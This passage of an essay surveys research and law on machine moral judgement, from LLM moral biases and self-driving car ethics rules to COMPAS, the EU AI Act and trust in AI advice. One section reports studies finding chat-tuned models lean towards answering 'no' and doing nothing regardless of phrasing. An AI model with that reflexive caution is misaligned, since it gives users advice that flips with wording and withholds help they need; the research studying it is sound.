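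Schröder and colleagues argue that models respond to how closely a text resembles their training data, not to its meaning. That fits GPT-4o mini well, but the evidence doesn't support so general a claim. Llama 3.1 70B's answers moved by 1.18 points, almost three times as much as GPT-4o mini's, so some models did respond to many of the changes. All four models are old, and the edited sentences are strange enough that a careless person might misread them too.

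The experiment still exposes a weakness in tests that use familiar material. High agreement on well-known scenarios may show only that a model was trained on them or on something similar. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compares five leading models with and without extended reasoning, warns against treating its own published dilemmas as new to models released after 2026. Takemoto's generated dilemmas are less vulnerable to this problem because there are too many combinations to memorise. But a model could do well without memorising them, because the published Moral Machine results already describe what people tend to prefer.

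### Answering "no" to both questions

Language models may show a human bias more strongly than people do. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic problems. Some problems set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models' answers to these were more altruistic than people's. The others set costs and benefits against moral rules, and on these the models showed a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than people did.

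A second study, with 474 participants, found a bias that people did not share. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping, so its advice depends on which question the user asks. A third study, with 491 participants and everyday dilemmas from Reddit, found both biases again.

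In the fourth study, researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the two biases, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The version trained only to predict text did not show the biases, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both strongly.

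This suggests that the biases came from the second stage of training, in which people decide what makes a good answer. Raters may reward a chatbot for being more cautious than they are themselves, which would be measurement bias. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and fine-tuning on human answers does not fix every problem. Centaur was also one of the four models tested by Schröder and colleagues, and it missed changes of meaning about as often as ordinary Llama 3.1 did.

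### Combining good and bad acts

More recent models also have consistent quirks. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave forced choices to ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2. They first described two people by one act each, asked which person was morally better, and used the answers to rate 229 acts on the Elo scale used in chess. They then described people by two acts each and rated 160 of these combinations.

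The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of the combinations, so the additive rule used for Moral Machine answers works fairly well here too. But all ten models rated extreme virtue higher than the sum would predict. Someone who had done one heroic thing and one minor wrong rated about 35 Elo points above someone who had done two minor good deeds, even though the sums were nearly equal. A gap of that size means winning about 55% of comparisons.

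Zhang and colleagues also put five such comparisons to 25 people, who disagreed. Judging by the models' ratings, all ten favoured the same person in each comparison. The models came from nine companies, so switching from one of these suppliers to another would not have produced the minority view.

### Training in a chosen preference

A developer who does not want to inherit a model's moral leanings can try to replace them. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o towards two preferences from economic theory. One version is purely self-interested. The other balances self-interest against a Kantian question: what would happen if everyone acted this way? In the standard formula, by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, the value of an action x when the other person does y is

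$$U = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

Here π(x, y) is the payoff the person actually gets, π(x, x) is what they would get if the other person did the same, and κ is the weight on the moral question, from 0 to 1.

Suppose two people can each cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5. Against a cooperator, cheating is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, and cooperating is worth 3. A self-interested person, with a κ of 0, cheats. Anyone with a κ above one half cooperates.

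Lu and colleagues calculated the best strategies for each preference in games of this kind, so the labels came from a formula rather than human judgements. They trained the models on those strategies and the reasoning behind them. The researchers then asked the models about self-driving cars, which were not part of the training games.

Both fine-tuned models gave answers in favor of cars that save the most lives, but their answers differed on whether to buy one. The self-interested model's answers were less favorable to buying when family members would be riding in the car, while the moral model gave the same answer whoever the passengers were. The original GPT-4o's answers consistently put other people first, even when its own side had a lot to lose.

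A small set of examples about games was enough to change answers about cars in a predictable direction, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to choose a model's values openly. This approach avoids a website's sampling bias and its visitors' prejudices, but whoever picks the formula and the value of κ makes the moral decision, and agreement with people cannot settle that choice. Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to buy ones that protect their passengers. The self-interested model is closer to that pattern than the moral one, so a test of similarity to people would favour it.

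## Legal limits on learned preferences and responsibility for the outcome

Lawmakers can decide which preferences a machine may act on, regardless of survey answers. Germany did this for self-driving cars. In 2016, its transport ministry, the BMVI, appointed a 14-member commission led by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The members included philosophers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report, the BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules, two of which directly concern the Moral Machine's questions.

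### Rules 7 and 9

Rule 7 applies when a car cannot avoid doing harm. Human life comes first, so the car must accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to people.

Rule 9 strictly prohibits choosing between people based on personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but states that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who do not.

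| Preference on the Moral Machine website | Position under the 2017 rules |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Accepted |
| More characters over fewer | Partly open |
| Younger over older, women over men, fit over large | Overruled |
| Higher social status over lower | Overruled, although the rule's examples do not mention status |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Partly accepted, but passengers have no general duty to sacrifice themselves |
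| Legal crossing over illegal | Not settled |
| Staying on course over swerving | Not settled |

Rule 9 seems to forbid counting victims and then to allow it. The commission explains that before a journey nobody knows who will be in danger. Suppose a car will one day have to hit either a group of three or one person alone. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four has a 25% chance of dying if the car spares the larger group, and a 75% chance if it spares the single person. Everyone therefore has a reason to want cars to spare the larger group. The commission compares this to vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it harms a few people.

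The argument works only if the rule reduces every road user's risk equally, which is the commission's own condition. A cyclist who always rides alone would never be in the larger group, so in such a dilemma the cyclist would die every time under the rule, but only half the time under a coin toss.

Even so, the commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree on whether this might be different if all the people involved were already in imminent danger, and they asked for more research. The distinction between people who are already in danger and people who are not resembles the one between the trolley problem's bystander and the people on the track. It is hard to apply to a skidding car, because who counts as already in danger depends on where the car would have gone.

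### From the rules to the law

In August 2017, the German government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In 2021, the government proposed a law for cars that operate without a driver in approved areas. The bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires every such car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one thing or another, human life has the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not give any further weight to personal characteristics.

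The Bundestag passed the bill with amendments in May 2021. The final law, quoted in slides by Sesing (2021), still includes the clause on personal features. But these provisions contain neither rule 9's ban on offsetting victims nor its remark about reducing injuries. A manufacturer that programs a car to hit fewer people can cite the duty to reduce harm, but the clause does not directly settle whether the car may swerve into a bystander to do so.

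The ban applies only once the car cannot avoid endangering someone. Before then, a car may slow down when it sees a child, because German traffic rules already require drivers to take special care around children and elderly people.

An inspector can easily check whether a system like the Moral Machine voting rule complies with a ban on weighing age by looking at whether its weight for age is zero. A neural network that steers from camera images has no such weight. An inspector could instead run 1,000 simulated emergencies in which the car must hit either an older or a younger person, who stand in otherwise identical positions and swap places at random. A car that ignored age would hit the older person about 500 times, and rarely fewer than 468 or more than 532. If it hit the older person 560 times, it would probably be responding to age or to something correlated with it. On real roads,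 a car that gives age no weight might still hit older people more often because they move out of the way more slowly.

### Whether to overrule the public

The commission bases its position on human dignity. It cites a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the military shoot down a hijacked plane. The court held that killing innocent passengers to save others would treat them as mere instruments. The commission acknowledges that this view is controversial but thinks lawmakers should follow it.

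That argument is a better explanation of the ban on sacrificing one person to save several than of the ban on considering age. When a car must hit either an old man or a young one, hitting one does not use him as a means of saving the other. The ban on considering age needs a different justification, such as the principle that every life has an equal claim to protection, however many years remain.

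The usual reply is that a younger person loses more years of life. The commission's own reasoning about vaccination can even support favouring the young, because everyone is young first. A rule that protects the young could lower each person's risk of dying early in exchange for a higher risk later. But people who are already old when the rule begins would face the higher risk without having had the earlier protection. People do not usually move between genders, or between wealth and poverty, the way they move from youth to old age, so the case for overruling preferences about gender and status is stronger than the case for overruling preferences about age.

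It is also unclear how much the ban conflicts with public opinion. Moral Machine visitors favoured the young in about three quarters of the dilemmas about age, but most people in Bigman and Gray's survey chose equal treatment when given that option.

The commission also raises an objection that applies even if everybody agrees. In its example, a car on a mountain road will either hit several children or go over a cliff. A human driver can choose to give up their own life, but a programmer who follows the moral consensus makes that choice for the person in the car. This is a good reason to be cautious about programming a car to sacrifice its passengers, but a weaker reason to reject a rule about pedestrians, who already depend on drivers they did not choose.

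### Other countries and the carmakers

In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of automated vehicles. The group, chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, recommended managing risk throughout ordinary driving and reducing inequalities between road users. For example, if cyclists suffer more harm than their share of traffic would predict, cars should leave them more room. A car's behaviour in a dilemma would then follow from how it distributes risk the rest of the time. The group did not propose using the Moral Machine's answers to rank victims.

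The EU's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a ban much like Germany's. When a risk to someone's life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. It also must not prioritize its passengers' lives over those of people outside the car, a question the German clause leaves open.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act has no rule about whom to spare. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

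In the United States, federal guidance from 2016 asked manufacturers to openly develop their methods for resolving ethical conflicts, with input from regulators, passengers and other road users. The guidance was voluntary, and the 2017 edition dropped the section on ethics.

No maker of self-driving cars is publicly known to use learned preferences about whom to spare. In 2016, a Mercedes-Benz manager suggested that its cars would put their passengers first, but the company then said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. This is limited reassurance, because companies disclose little about how their cars behave in emergencies. Some also train their software on recordings of human driving. If drivers swerve more readily for some people than for others, a model could learn the same habit even if nobody asked a moral question.

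### One death and five excuses

Suppose a city lets a company run driverless taxis that handle emergencies using a rule averaged from people's answers on a website. One taxi's brakes fail, and it can hit either an executive or a homeless man. The two options are otherwise alike, and the taxi hits the homeless man. His family wants to know who is responsible.

| Group | What it controlled | Its excuse |
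|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Their own clicks | The website offered no way to treat the two alike |
| Dataset builders | The characters and the questions | They described opinions and did not tell anyone to build a car from them |
| Model developers | The features and the method of averaging | The model reproduces what people chose |
| Taxi company | Where and when the cars run | It bought an approved system and could not inspect the weights |
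| Officials | The conditions for approval | The car passed every test, and the public's answers supported its choices |

The last excuse shifts the blame back to the respondents, so each group blames another. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Each group did something necessary for the death, but none decided that this man should die.

The respondents have the best excuse, because each contributed only one of about 1.3 million sets of weights to the average and did not know that a taxi would use it. The developers, the taxi company and the officials have weaker excuses. The developers could have removed social status from the model in an afternoon, and they chose a rule that turns a mild preference into the same decision every time. The taxi company could have refused to buy a system it could not test, and the officials could have asked how the car chooses between people. The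 dataset builders fall between the respondents and these groups. If they warned against this use, most of the responsibility passes to whoever ignored the warning.

A law can break the circle by naming in advance who is responsible. Britain's Act requires an authorised company to answer for how each self-driving car behaves. The German bill divides the duties. The manufacturer must assess the risks and formally declare that the car meets the legal requirements, the keeper must maintain it, and a human supervisor must be able to switch off the self-driving function remotely. A federal agency approves the model, and a state authority approves the area where it operates. This division makes it easier to identify who failed in a particular duty, but it also creates more parties who can blame someone else.

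Compensation is simpler, because German law makes a car's keeper liable for most injuries even if the keeper was not at fault. But the family may also want to know why the taxi swerved. The bill requires the keeper to store data such as the car's position, speed and software version after an accident, but not how the software classified the people in front of the car or scored the alternatives. An investigator could therefore establish that the taxi swerved without learning that it did so because one man looked homeless.

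There may also be nobody to blame for a death. The BMVI report treats any killing by an autonomous car as a wrong, but compares the manufacturer to an airbag maker, which is not liable for a death caused by an airbag inflating improperly if it did everything that could reasonably be expected. The comparison suits a brake failure better than a learned preference, because the airbag malfunctioned, whereas the taxi did what its developers had trained it to do.

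### What a defendant may learn about a score

Criminal defendants face a similar difficulty with risk scores. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. His COMPAS scores were high, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison.

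Loomis appealed. He argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret, that he was being judged by the behaviour of a group, and that the score improperly used his gender. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he had seen his scores and could check the information behind them, which came from public records and his own answers. Under the ruling, he had no right to learn how COMPAS weighted that information.

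This lets a defendant find and correct an error in the file, such as three earlier arrests listed instead of one, but neither the defendant nor the judge can tell whether the formula gives arrests too much weight. A defendant who knew the weights could at least hire an expert to challenge them, although this would not settle which of the conflicting measures of fairness COMPAS should satisfy.

The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Reports containing a score must warn judges that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about how it classifies minorities, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. They must also say that the tool's developer did not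 design it for sentencing.

These limits are hard to enforce. A judge can read the score, let it influence the sentence and then write down other reasons. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy for the defendant seemed to affect the federal judges' decisions, but they did not mention it in their reasons. A judge who is warned that a tool may be biased against minorities also cannot work out from the warning how much to adjust a score of 8.

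### Courts under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to the risk they pose. Its high-risk category includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Providers must document how their high-risk systems work, manage the quality and possible biases of the training data, and make human oversight possible.

In the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, the European Commission gives examples of what the category covers:

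| System | Classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Suggests a decision based on the outcomes of similar past cases | High-risk |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case | High-risk |
| Sorts new claims by type of case | Exempt |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | High-risk |
| Arranges documented events into a chronology | Not high-risk |
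| Checks a judge's finished draft for facts it has not addressed | Exempt, if it does not suggest the answers |

The second row covers systems trained on past rulings. A developer would have to examine those rulings for historical bias, but could not determine from the law what an unbiased ruling would have been. The chronologies are more debatable because the Service Desk treats them as a way of organising evidence, but a model that leaves out an event could change how a judge sees the case.

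The category depends on what a system's provider intends it for, so it fits specialised court software better than a general chatbot that a judge uses. Recital 61, part of the Act's introductory text, states the general principle that AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

Most of these rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements for high-risk court systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into certain regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that developers need, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026,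 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This goes further than *Loomis*, but the organisation need not reveal the formula.

### How people weigh a machine's verdict

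Human oversight protects people only if the overseer judges the machine's advice well. One risk is that people reject good advice because a machine gave it. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which has one author from Google DeepMind, tested this with 230 participants. The participants read answers to dilemmas, each written by a person or by one of two GPT-3.5 models. They guessed whether a person or a machine had written each answer and said whether they agreed with it.

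Participants correctly identified whether a person or AI had written an answer 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. They agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, regardless of who had written them. Yet in the hardest dilemmas, such as pushing a man off a footbridge, they agreed more with the AI's answers than with people's. They apparently liked many of these answers while believing a person had written them.

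The study does not show that the belief caused the disagreement. Garcia and colleagues did not tell participants whether a person or a machine had written each answer, so disliking an answer may have led some participants to guess that a machine wrote it. The effect was not significant for the hardest dilemmas with the newer model, and both models are several years old.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided the first problem by controlling what people knew. The Wharton School researchers took 20 questions from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They had GPT-4 answer the same questions in his style, then randomly assigned 642 people to three groups.

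| What participants saw | Chose AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 53.7% |

The clearest result comes from the last two rows, where the answers were identical, so naming the sources reduced support for the AI by about 7 percentage points. The larger rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret because the question also changed. The first group said whom they would prefer to ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. A person can find a chatbot's answer useful and still want a human adviser who will take responsibility for it.

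Appiah attributed the AI's success to its persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average", according to Knowledge at Wharton. If so, people prefer its advice partly because it expresses familiar views well. Their preference would not show that the advice is right, just as Delphi's agreement with its crowdworkers does not show that its judgements are right.

People may also follow advice they say they distrust. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted human advisers more than AI ones but still shifted their judgements towards the AI's advice. In an experiment with 1,269 people, *Justification optional* found that participants accepted a chatbot's moral advice just as readily when it came without reasons. The same was true when they believed the adviser was human, so they may have followed the advice because it offered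 an easy way out of the dilemma. *Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022) found that people trusted an algorithm's ethical advice even after learning something about its training data that should have made them suspicious.

Telling a judge or a dispatcher where advice came from may therefore lower their opinion of it without making them think more independently. A more promising safeguard is to have them record a provisional decision before they see the machine's. A court could then compare the two and ask the judge to explain any change.
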